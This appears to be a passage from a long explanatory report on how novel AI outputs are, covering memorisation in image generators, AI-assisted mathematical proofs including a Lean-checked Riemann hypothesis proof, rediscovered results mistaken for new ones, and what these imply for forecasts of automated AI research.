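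Gurioli and colleagues tested only Type 1 and Type 2 clones. For the two looser types, a fragment may be a reworking of one program or a generalisation from many, so there is no single correct source to score a search against. For example, nobody could say which program `total += sum(prices)` came from, because thousands of programs add up a list that way. The researchers leave near misses, and semantic clones where feasible, to future work. Until someone finds a way to test for them, a low copying rate for code will be weak evidence of how often models reuse the design of an existing program while writing new statements.

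## Whether recombined image fragments are new

For image generators, the question about reuse is whether a picture is new if every part of it was in the training data but the whole was not. Researchers can test for this kind of reuse by training a small generator on a few thousand known pictures and searching all of them for the parts of an output. In simple cases, they can also calculate in advance what the generator will produce.

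### From noise to a picture

Stable Diffusion and many other image generators are diffusion models. During training, a neural network learns to predict the random noise that a program has added to pictures, at levels from faint grain to pure static. To make a picture, the program starts from static and repeatedly removes a little of the noise the network predicts until a clean picture remains. In a text-to-image model, the network also receives an embedding of the prompt, which influences each step.

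A network that learned this task perfectly would only return its training pictures. For a noisy picture *x*, the best possible guess at the clean original is a weighted average of the training pictures *x*ᵢ:

best guess = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, with *w*ᵢ proportional to exp(−‖*x* − *x*ᵢ‖²/2σ²),

where σ is the noise level and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the training set has two one-pixel pictures, black (−1) and white (1), and the noisy pixel is at 0.2. When σ is 1, white gets a weight of 0.60. When σ is 0.5 the weight is 0.83, and when σ is 0.25 it is 0.998. The pixel also moves towards white as the program removes noise, which raises the weight further.

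Kamb and Ganguli (2024) explain in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* that if a diffusion model learned its target exactly, each full-sized picture it generated would be a copy of a training picture. Any originality must therefore come from failing to learn the target exactly. This leaves the question of why that failure produces sensible pictures.

### What counts as a copied picture

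The simplest way to compare two pictures is pixel distance, the square root of the average squared difference between their pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) generally counted an output as a copy if it was within 0.15 of a training picture. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.

Pixel distance is a poor test for copying when pictures are plain. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, even a threshold of 0.05 mostly flagged blue skies and green landscapes, which look like many other pictures. Nasr and colleagues instead compared the distance to the nearest training picture with the average distance to the 50 nearest. This test counted one output as a copy because it was 0.07 from its nearest neighbour and more than 0.2 from almost everything else. It did not count a blue sky that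 was 0.06 from its nearest neighbour, because the sky was about as close to many other pictures.

*Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler version of this test, which counts an output as a copy if its nearest training image is less than a third as far away as the second nearest. The rule can miss copies when the training set contains duplicates, because the two nearest images may then be the same.

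Pixel distance also misses copies that someone has flipped, cropped or recoloured. Self-supervised copy detection, or SSCD, is an embedding trained to recognise a picture after such edits. *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (2022) tested it with a million reference pictures and 50,000 queries, of which 10,000 were true copies. CLIP, an embedding trained to match pictures with captions, places pictures of the same subject close together, whether or not one copies the other.

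*Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2022) compared ten such detectors. The table shows each detector's mean average precision, which is 100 when every true match ranks above every false one.

| Test | SSCD | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Find the source of a square pasted into another picture | 89.8 | 59.5 |
| Find the source when a generator has redrawn 80% of the picture | 96.1 | 8.8 |
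| Find other photographs of the same Paris landmark | 45.8 | 68.9 |

SSCD scores are cosine similarities, and researchers disagree about how high a score has to be to count as a match, so a copying rate is hard to interpret without its threshold. According to *MONET* (2026), SSCD's developers recommend 0.75, at which 90% of the flagged pairs in their benchmark are real copies. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) uses 0.7, Somepalli and colleagues use 0.5, and some tests of newer generators use 0.3.

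A single score for the whole picture can also miss a collage. Suppose a generator places a car from one training photo beside a tree from another. If the output were at a distance of 0.1 from both photos, the photos could be at most 0.2 apart. A good embedding places them further apart than that because they have nothing in common, so the output can't be that close to both. Somepalli and colleagues deal with this by cutting each embedding into chunks, comparing matching chunks and keeping the highest similarity.

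### Copying in the first large generators

Somepalli and colleagues counted a generated picture as replicating training content if an object in its foreground or background appeared identically in a training picture, apart from minor changes such as a flip or crop. They first trained models on photographs of celebrities. A model trained on 300 photographs mostly reproduced them, and one trained on 3,000 did so occasionally. The outputs of a model trained on the full set were no closer to the training photographs than those photographs were to one another.

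They then gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 the captions of 9,000 random training pictures. About 170 of the results (1.88%) had an SSCD similarity above 0.5 to a training picture, though never to the one whose caption was used. Some phrases brought back a particular object. For example, "Canvas Wall Art Print" produced the same sofa about 20% of the time. The 1.88% probably understates copying from the whole training set, because the search covered less than 0.6% of it. But people who don't write prompts in the style of training captions may see fewer copies.

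To look for the worst case, Nasr and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from each. Different starting noise normally gives different pictures, so they treated ten or more nearly identical results as a sign of memorisation. They recovered 109 training pictures, or one for every 3,200 captions. With Imagen, a Google model, the same method recovered 23 pictures from 1,000 captions. These rates count only near-identical copies of whole pictures, so they don't contradict the higher figure for shared objects.

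Duplication explains much of the copying, but not all of it. Most of the pictures Nasr and colleagues recovered from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, although the search was biased towards such pictures. Somepalli and colleagues found that the closest matches had an average of 34.1 copies, compared with 11.6 for a random training picture. But removing duplicates from CIFAR-10 only reduced the number of training pictures recovered from models trained on it from 1,280 to 986. Imagen also reproduced 3 of the 500 most unusual pictures in its training data, each of which occurred only once.

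### Newer generators and partial copies

*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, found that removing near-duplicates from the training data of small models cut potentially memorised pictures fivefold. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) tested the finished model on 500 prompts that had made earlier versions reproduce training pictures. Only 32 gave a result above 0.30 on SSCD, a low bar for a copy. Prompts chosen for older models can't reveal pictures that only the new one memorised, so the test doesn't give an overall copying rate.

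The problem also affects autoregressive generators, which, unlike diffusion models, build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. *Localizing and Mitigating Memorization in Image Autoregressive Models* (2025) reports that researchers could extract 672 training pictures from one such model and 75 from another.

Much of the remaining copying is partial. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) used 1,826 prompts known to trigger memorised pictures in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Only 39 of the outputs (2.1%) were pixel-level copies, but most of the others shared a layout with the source. Di, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, measured copying by region and found more of it than whole-picture methods had. They also linked single outputs to clusters of similar training pictures, so an output may have no single original.

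Online shops can create such clusters by photographing a person in a blank T-shirt and pasting thousands of designs onto the photo. The pictures all differ, so a filter for duplicates can miss them. Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, combined 108 product phrases with words like "floral" and "blue" and used the combinations as prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4. They traced 67 reused templates to 43 of the phrases. The prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced a real person's face.

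Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux-Schnell and Midjourney v6.1 also reproduced templates, though less than older models did. Some outputs mixed sources, such as one that combined a tattoo from one photo with hair from another. Automatic comparisons often missed reuse that people could see, so Yarkoni and colleagues had 70 volunteers check their examples. The volunteers mostly agreed with the researchers.

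It is unclear how often this happens in ordinary use. Yarkoni and colleagues ran 35 short prompts written by real users, and 15 produced a known template on the older model. But they chose prompts that contained their product phrases, and those phrases appeared in only about 0.2% of the 7.13 million Midjourney prompts they searched.

A picture can also be new in every part and still show something familiar. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 generators in March 2026 on prompts for 201 fictional characters, celebrities and logos. Most generators produced something recognisable for 30% to 45% of the prompts. When the prompt described the subject without naming it, the average was still 27% to 28%. These rates are rough, because the model that judged the pictures was right only 68% of the time on a labelled test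 set. They also don't measure whether a generator copied a particular picture, since it can draw Wonder Woman in a pose that no training picture contains.

### Why training doesn't end in copying

Bonnaire and colleagues trained diffusion models on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale pictures of faces and checked their outputs during training. The models began to make good pictures after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of faces. Copying began after roughly 300 steps for each face in the training set. With 1,000 faces, the model therefore makes good pictures without copying from about 100,000 to 300,000 steps, and with 10,000 faces, until about 3 million steps.

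Larger training sets postponed copying even when every step used the whole set, so that all models had seen each face equally often. The delay therefore doesn't come from seeing each face less often. Larger networks reached both points sooner. Copying never starts if the training set exceeds a certain size, which depends on the network.

The same pattern appears in at least one large generator. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that after 262,144 steps of continued training, Stable Diffusion 2.1's outputs were about twice as similar to their nearest training pictures as they had been at 8,192 steps, and some were replicas.

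Staying inside the window explains why a model doesn't copy its training images, but not what it draws instead. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained two models on sets of faces with no pictures in common, then started both from the same noise. With up to 100 faces each, the models returned different faces, each from its own training set. With 1,000, the outputs resembled training faces but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two models drew nearly the same face, which no longer resembled any face in either set.

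This is strong evidence that the output is novel in the sense that it does not depend on particular examples. Leave-one-out tests remove one picture, whereas this experiment replaced all 100,000 and the output hardly changed. The experiment does not show that the output is independent of the data as a whole, since both sets came from one collection of celebrity photographs. The result also makes the output look less inventive, because any similar model trained on enough of these photographs would presumably have produced the same face.

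### A formula for the mosaic

Kamb and Ganguli attribute the new pictures to two limits on convolutional networks, a common type of image network. Each pixel's next value depends only on a window of nearby pixels, and the network applies the same rule everywhere in the picture, regardless of a pixel's position. They worked out the best possible guess under these limits. It is a weighted average like the one above, but it averages small patches from any position in the training pictures, with the weights calculated separately for each pixel.

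They proved that every pixel in the finished picture has the colour of the central pixel of the training patch that most closely matches the pixel's surroundings. In their simplest example, the training set is one black picture and one white one, and patches are three pixels by three. A perfect learner could return only those two pictures. Under this rule, a picture is possible if every pixel has the majority colour of the three-by-three patch centred on it. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide meet this condition, and there are about 4.9 million ways to arrange them in a picture 32 pixels wide whose edges wrap around.

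The formula predicts the output of a real network from its starting noise, without any training. Kamb and Ganguli fitted only the size of the window at each stage. The median *r*², which is 1 for a perfect prediction, was between 0.89 and 0.96 for networks trained on digits, clothes, small photographs and faces. The formula also reproduced mistakes such as trousers with three legs. In the late stages the window is less than about five pixels wide, so each part of the picture can start a leg without information about how many there already are.

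Larger generators also use attention, which breaks the formula's main assumption by letting distant parts of a picture influence one another. For one such model trained on CIFAR-10, the formula's predictions matched the model's outputs with a median *r*² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a formula that only returns training pictures. The model often seemed to turn the predicted mosaic into a coherent object. The evidence for mosaics is therefore very good for small convolutional networks but partial for networks with attention. Nobody has shown that a similar formula predicts the output of a commercial text-to-image model.

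The two experiments are consistent because two sets of 100,000 faces probably contain nearly the same small patches of skin, hair and background. Models that assemble such patches would therefore generate the same face whichever set they were trained on.

### Collage or composition

*Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes two readings of this kind of evidence. Critics say that generators stitch together patterns from their training data, so the outputs derive from earlier work. Defenders say that generators interpolate between training examples, so an output almost always differs in structure from any single example.

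Kamb and Ganguli's theorem traces each pixel's colour to a training patch, so critics can call the images collages in a literal sense. A defender can reply that any writing is also made of existing pieces if the pieces are small enough. Nearly all the two-token runs in Merrill and colleagues' human texts were already in the corpus, and nobody would call those texts collages. Patch size matters for pictures as n-gram length does for text, because a whole tattoo or sofa can be traced to its source but five pixels of shadow cannot.

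On this view, what matters is whether the reused pieces are larger or more frequent than chance would explain. Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, found a way to measure this. They trained diffusion models on artificial strings built by fixed rules, so they could count every valid fragment. If a model produces *N* valid fragments, of which *C* are in the training set, and the training set covers a share *f* of all valid fragments, the estimated rate of copying is

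λ = (*C* − *Nf*)/(*N*(1 − *f*)).

Suppose a model produces 1,000 fragments, 700 of them are in the training set, and the training set contains 60% of all possible fragments. A model that didn't favor training fragments would match about 600 times by chance, so λ is (700 − 600)/(1,000 − 600), or 0.25. A quarter of the fragments are then best explained as copies, although 70% match the training set.

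Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found that models memorised examples made of common fragments first, even when every training example was unique. Models produced the common fragments too often before they copied whole examples, and the same happened in models trained on images. This supports part of the critics' case, because a generator can favour common fragments without reproducing any whole training image. But λ counts every such bias as copying, even a mere preference for common patterns. Calculating λ also requires knowing all the valid fragments, which is impossible for photographs.

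The evidence therefore doesn't support one answer for all generated pictures. The faces generated after training on 100,000 photographs are new by any measure based on finding a source image, even if every patch resembles one in the training data. When a generated picture puts a new floral design on a shop's old photograph of a model, only the design is new. The person with one model's hair and another's tattoo is a new combination of two copied parts, and calling the whole picture original would hide both sources.

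### Similarity of style

Copy detectors are meant to ignore a new subject painted in a known artist's style. *DiffSim* (2024) describes artistic style as global characteristics such as colour, brushwork, composition and perspective, which two images can share even when no object or patch matches. When Somepalli and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for paintings by about 20 named artists, some results reproduced known works, while others copied the style but little of the content.

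Researchers measure similarity in style with embeddings such as CSD, which is trained to group pictures by style labels instead of by subject. Comparing an output with an artist's pictures then gives a similarity score even if the output copies none of them. This detects borrowing of style that pixel distance and SSCD miss, and it can link the output to a body of work instead of a single picture.

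A high score is weak evidence of where the style came from, because many artists may work in the same style and a prompt can describe a style without naming an artist. Human painters also imitate one another, so the score should be compared with a human baseline, such as how closely other painters in the same movement resemble the artist. Somepalli and colleagues left style out of their definition of replication because judgements of style are highly subjective and many pictures, such as unfiltered photographs, have no well-defined style.

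## Whether models produce results absent from the literature

Mathematics is the clearest test of whether a model can go beyond its training corpus in substance as well as in wording. Judging whether a picture is new requires choosing how to compare pictures, whereas a theorem is new if nobody had proved it before. For famous problems, mathematicians know whether anybody has. If a problem was still open when a model solved it, the corpus held no solution to copy, and a computer can check the model's proof.

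### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers, numbers with a real and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis says that every other zero has real part 1/2. The zeros matter because their positions determine how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from its expected value.

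Alpöge published no paper but released 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Volunteers spent the next day on the code, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the proof is correct. Several independently written programs accepted it. The volunteers also confirmed that the final theorem was exactly the expert-vetted statement already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which ruled out a proof of some easier statement with the same name.

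Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis. An earlier published proof would therefore have been noticed, so no one needs to search the literature for one. The closest thing to a rival is a manuscript of more than 900 pages that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI and had shared with a few mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted it hours after the announcement. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The manuscript takes a different approach, and by Masullo's account it is far from ready.

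In 2024 Larry Guth and James Maynard improved a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis that had resisted improvement for more than 50 years. The mathematician Terence Tao called the advance "still very far from fully resolving this conjecture" in Scientific American's *The Biggest Problem in Mathematics Is Finally a Step Closer*. In October 2026 OpenAI released two proofs of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that excludes the zeros from a strip but doesn't require them to lie on a single line.

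### What Alpöge contributed

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* counts 377 OpenAI results from October, most of which came from a simple prompt. It contrasts these with the Riemann proof, for which Alpöge used his expertise to steer Claude through repeated attempts. His timeline starts on 6 October with one of OpenAI's newly published results and ends on 16 November. By his account, he thought of combining two techniques that worked in a simplified setting and found the right counterpart of that setting for the real problem. Claude then outpaced him, and he admits he has not mastered large parts of the argument.

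In an earlier attempt with less steering, Anthropic asked Claude to settle the hypothesis. Claude instead raised the proven minimum share of zeros with real part 1/2 to 67.2%. According to Scientific American, it tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 subordinate copies of itself do the vetting. Maynard saw no way to get from these approaches to the full hypothesis. Even a proven share of 100% would allow rare exceptions, because there are infinitely many zeros. Anthropic called the result an unintended by-product and evidence that models can extend the reach of mathematicians' ideas.

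Alpöge accounts for only part of the difference between the two attempts, because OpenAI's October results were public by the second and Claude could build on them. The proof was therefore new to history, but it started partly from a result that another company's model had produced weeks earlier.

### How new the argument is

A new theorem can be proved with an old method. Alpöge's argument derives from one that Sergei Stepanov used to prove an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements. Stepanov wanted to bound the number of points on a curve. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, where a zero of multiplicity *m* counts *m* times. If a polynomial vanishes with multiplicity *m* at each of *N* points, then *mN* can't exceed *D*, so *N* is at most *D*/*m*, and a higher multiplicity gives a tighter bound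 for the same degree. For example, a polynomial of degree 100 that vanishes with multiplicity five at every point allows at most 20 points.

Differentiating detects multiplicity. For example, (*x* − 3)² is zero at 3, and so is its derivative. Whole numbers have no derivative, so this method has no obvious counterpart over the integers. The proof imitates multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn a function with one group's symmetries into a function with another's. Each lift corresponds to one more order of multiplicity. For a sum over primes up to *X*, Claude proposed a chain of about √*X* lifts, or about a thousand for primes up to a million. Alpöge singles out this suggestion as the one that would astonish other mathematicians.

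The proof is built mostly from existing work. Terence Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, on his first reading, the proof appeared to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and on the Langlands program, a web of conjectures linking number theory to the study of symmetry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that it basically contains everything the subject has produced in 50 years.

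This doesn't make the proof derivative. In March 2026 Tao had said that mathematicians prize the hypothesis because they expect a proof to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously unconnected areas. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, quotes this remark and says that the proof is too long and rough to tell whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere. The use of a chain of theta lifts in place of Stepanov's multiplicity looks like a new connection. But according to Maier, nobody could explain the whole proof two days after the release, so any verdict on its methods is provisional.

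It should become easier to judge whether the proof's method is new as the proof gets shorter. The written version that Alpöge withheld ran to about 60,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he had announced more than 250,000 pages, a figure he later called a joke. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports that both versions passed his own checks. He is also writing a guide in the style of ordinary number theory. Its 265-page draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it doesn't yet prove, and lists the published results the Lean code relies on. That list is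 the closest thing so far to a search for precedents for the method, because any part of the proof not on it may be new.

### Proofs whose methods experts recognise

Experts could immediately tell where the methods behind some other 2026 results came from, including two about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians had long asked whether, within a finite time, a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point at which some quantity such as the speed of rotation becomes infinite. In September, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University proved that it can for several fluid equations, including Euler's equations for a frictionless fluid, if a smooth external force acts on the fluid.

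Tao (2026) called this a remarkable achievement and explained that it extends an approach by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Their approach builds the flow in stages, adding small, rapidly varying corrections that the slower parts of the flow amplify until the corrections dominate. Earlier work had made this succeed only with a rougher force, so the result was new but the strategy was known. The pair's November proof concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction, with no external force. Tao similarly judged that it follows one of the paths that experts had expected to work. The pair construct an approximate solution numerically, then prove that an exact one lies nearby. AI contributed heavily to both results, which came from people who already knew the field well.

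Experts can trace a method to earlier work only if they are reading the proof that the computer checked. Torres describes an October 2026 paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the written proof of an earlier OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes equations with the Lean proof released alongside it, and found that the two don't correspond. The Lean check shows that the theorem is true but not that the written argument is valid, so a reader who credits the model with the ideas in the written proof may be crediting it with ideas that the verified proof never used.

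### Announced discoveries that were already in print

It is much harder to establish that a problem is open when it is obscure. Paul Erdős left more than a thousand questions, which Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, catalogues on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. He deleted the post after Bloom objected that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no paper with a solution. GPT-5 had found papers with solutions by searching the literature.

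GPT-5's solutions were already in existing papers, but finding them was still useful because Bloom had missed those papers despite spending years collecting these problems. The error was in treating a catalogue entry as proof that no answer existed. The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians have worked on it since Erdős posed it in 1946, so there is no similar doubt about whether it was still open. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a model had resolved it. Williams describes this as the first time a language model settled a somewhat famous problem.

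In chemistry, too, a known result can be mistaken for a new one. MatterGen, a diffusion model from Microsoft, generates crystal structures with requested properties. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (2025), Zeni and colleagues reported making one of its proposals in the laboratory, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen (TaCr₂O₆) whose stiffness was within 20% of the target. Mikkel Juelsholt then argued, in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (2025), that the sample was a compound described in 1972 and included in MatterGen's training data.

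The match was easy to miss because the older entry has a different formula, Ta₁/₂Cr₁/₂O₂. In MatterGen's proposal each metal has its own fixed positions in the crystal, whereas in the real material tantalum and chromium share the same positions at random. A program that compares formulas or ordered structures would treat them as different substances. MatterGen did meet its stiffness target, but the compound is no longer evidence that the model had designed something new, which is what its developers had chosen it to demonstrate.

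### How people now look for precedents

Checking that a proof is correct does not show that it is new. Eight days before the Riemann announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask of any AI-written Lean proof, which Torres lists. A proof that someone else published in 1965 would pass all four. The questions are whether the Lean version of the theorem means what mathematicians mean by it, whether the code contains errors, whether what was proved matches what was claimed, and whether a false proof could exploit flaws in Lean itself.

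Tao and other mathematicians keep a public list of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. It separates solutions for which a later search found a precedent from those for which it found none, and it lists literature searches and partial results separately. An entry can change category when someone finds an old paper. The maintainers warn that nobody has searched the literature exhaustively for many of the problems, so the open status of those problems is provisional. They also warn that some problems have flawed wording that admits a trivial answer, which may not be the one Erdős wanted, and that the list can't give a success rate because people tend to report successes rather than failures.

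These searches work best when the question is always stated in much the same way. Someone checking whether a numbered Erdős problem was already solved can search for papers that cite it, but may still miss a general theorem that solves it without mentioning Erdős. Experts who searched for the sources of generated research proposals had the same trouble when a proposal described a known method in new terms. A failed search is stronger evidence that a result is new when the problem has had more attention, which is why nobody doubts that the Riemann proof was the first.

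### Controlling what the model could have seen

Researchers can ensure in advance that an answer is not in the corpus, rather than searching for it afterwards, for example by asking questions whose answers nobody has published. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians did this in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues). They posted ten questions from their own research, having already proved the answers, and kept those answers encrypted for about a week. The best public models got two right. Google DeepMind's research system Aletheia solved six, according to most of the experts who read its proofs.

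A specialist had already answered each of these questions, which makes them a fairer sample of everyday research than famous open problems, and the known answers made the proofs easier to grade. The answers were not completely secret, because a sketch of one proof turned out to be on its author's website. An unpublished answer may also follow easily from published theorems, so a correct solution shows that the model did not copy the answer, but not how far it had to go beyond its sources. The models have also improved a great deal since February, so the scores don't reflect what the models could do by December.

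Another way is to train a model only on text from before a chosen year and test it on later discoveries. Tshitoyan and colleagues did an early version of this in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (2019). They computed an embedding for each word in about three million scientific abstracts, using only the words that appear near it. They then took the materials that the abstracts had not yet linked to thermoelectrics, which turn heat into electricity, and ranked them by how close their embeddings were to that of the word "thermoelectric". To test the ranking, they repeated it using only abstracts from before each of several cutoff years. On average, the top 50 materials were eight times as likely as a random unstudied material to appear in thermoelectric research within the next five years.

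The program could not have read about those studies, so its corpus did not state the links, though it did contain them as patterns in the words that appeared near the materials' names. But the test measured which materials researchers went on to study, and researchers read the same abstracts, so the program may have succeeded partly by predicting where the field was already heading.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test, in which a model trained on everything written up to 1911 would try to arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If the corpus contained nothing written after the cutoff, success would be strong evidence that the model had gone beyond its training data. But it is difficult to keep later text out, because some scanned books are misdated and later editions add newer introductions and footnotes. The person writing the prompt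 also knows the answer and may hint at it through the choice of question. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the text that survives from before 1911 is a tiny fraction of what a modern model trains on, and the model might fail for lack of data.

### What scores on wording and meaning would have missed

A novelty score that compares text with a corpus can be low even when the result is highly novel. The theorem at the end of Alpöge's code is a statement that had been in Mathlib for years, and its definition matches Mathlib's character for character. Any n-gram search would flag that line as a copy, which is what the volunteers had insisted on. The new contribution was a valid proof of the statement.

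The rest of the proof would distort the scores in a different way. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, 999 of them standard and one that nobody had thought of. Averaging over the text would rate the proof 99.9% familiar. Embeddings would do no better, since a paper on theta lifts lies close to other papers on theta lifts whether or not it proves anything. The rewriting from 17 million lines to 76,000 changed nearly all the wording but none of the five theorems, so the two versions could get widely different originality scores.

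High novelty scores can also mislead, since MatterGen's formula differed from the one in its training data. The Davydov group found that correct answers to school mathematics problems stay close to the corpus, but this is little evidence about whether a model could prove something new. Testing that requires a question whose answer is not in the corpus.

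## What the evidence implies for forecasts of automated AI research

Forecasts of explosive AI progress depend on a feedback loop in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces better AI systems. The *Technical primer* published by the British government's AI Security Institute in November 2026 reports that AI agents write code, run experiments and, in some projects, propose and test their own ideas, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. If AI systems took over those jobs too, the loop would run without people, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

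Some people doubt that this will happen because they doubt that models can supply new ideas. Their argument has three steps:

1. What models produce stays close to their training data.
2. A system like that can apply known ideas but can't discover new ones.
3. AI research needs new ideas, so automation will stall once AI systems have used up the known ones.

The AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and gave novelty as one reason.

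*Does AI speed up research?* makes the argument more explicitly by comparing research to picking apples. A robot costs less to run than a human picker but reaches only the low branches, so the two may pick the same number of apples and leave the tree in very different states. By this account, as of March 2026, agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of a professional's work. Running an agent twice did not give two weeks' worth, because the second run went after the same easy improvements. The paper concludes that AI lacks the taste to find groundbreaking ideas. Its evidence about novelty is what agents achieved, not how far their outputs were from a corpus.

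### Whether a low novelty score predicts failure to discover

Like the Riemann proof, a discovery in AI research can consist almost entirely of familiar material. Changing one term in a model's training objective could be an important advance, yet almost all of the code would stay the same.

Nobody appears to have scored the outputs of many models for novelty and checked whether the scores predict which models make discoveries. This would be hard to do because the exact scores come from small open models, while the discoveries come from commercial ones. The step in the argument from novelty to discovery has therefore not been measured, and tests of what agents can discover are better evidence for forecasts.

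### How much AI research needs new ideas

According to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, expecting substantial automation soon requires believing that AI research consists largely of finding optimisations in complex software, designing and testing experiments, and building interfaces. It also requires believing that much of this work reduces to software engineering. If both are true, models would need only a high level of human competence rather than genius.

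In *Automating AI Research* (2026), published in his newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argues that AI systems are already good enough at coding to automate a major part of AI research. In a later reply to a reader in the newsletter, he concedes that there is little evidence that AI can produce insights that change a whole field. But he expects companies to become faster and leaner even if AI improves only at engineering.

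Some gains come from tuning. Prime Intellect set agents to work on a public contest to train a small language model (124 million parameters) to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible. The starting point was 3,290 steps. The winning changes were to the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters, and included caps and floors on the size of each update. The agents knew from the start that a better method existed, which researchers usually don't know.

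How much the remaining work matters depends on its share of the total. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, invokes Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI makes a share *a* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, then

overall speed-up = 1/((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*).

Making 80% of the work a hundred times faster gives an overall speed-up of 4.8, and doing the same for half of it gives just under 2. Even if the automated part took no time, the overall speed-up would be 1/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the share of the work that is automated.

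The formula can also be used to estimate the minimum share of work that AI must have sped up to produce an observed acceleration. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If AI had caused all of it, AI would have to have sped up at least half of the work.

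That figure is rough, because METR's estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, which would put the minimum share between 9% and 66%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Still, the estimate suggests that a good part of AI research at a leading company needs few ideas that models can't supply.

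Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has listed more than sixty tasks that make up research at an AI company and rated how far current systems automate each, from 0 to 5. Counting the automated tasks isn't enough to estimate the overall speedup, because under Amdahl's law the work that isn't automated limits it. Choosing a research direction may be only one task on the list and still hold up all the others.

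### Rediscovering a method the model had not seen

Epoch AI has also tested discovery directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which two models had to invent a better way to train a model after its initial training. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to beat a strong existing method.

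OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and it reached only 15% when the researchers compared scores after similar training times. Sol seems to have achieved this gain by copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The test measures discovery only if the model's training cutoff falls before SDPO appeared. Otherwise a high score may come from memory. Between the design of the test and the write-up, OpenAI and Anthropic released models with more recent training data, so the task no longer tests discovery for those models.

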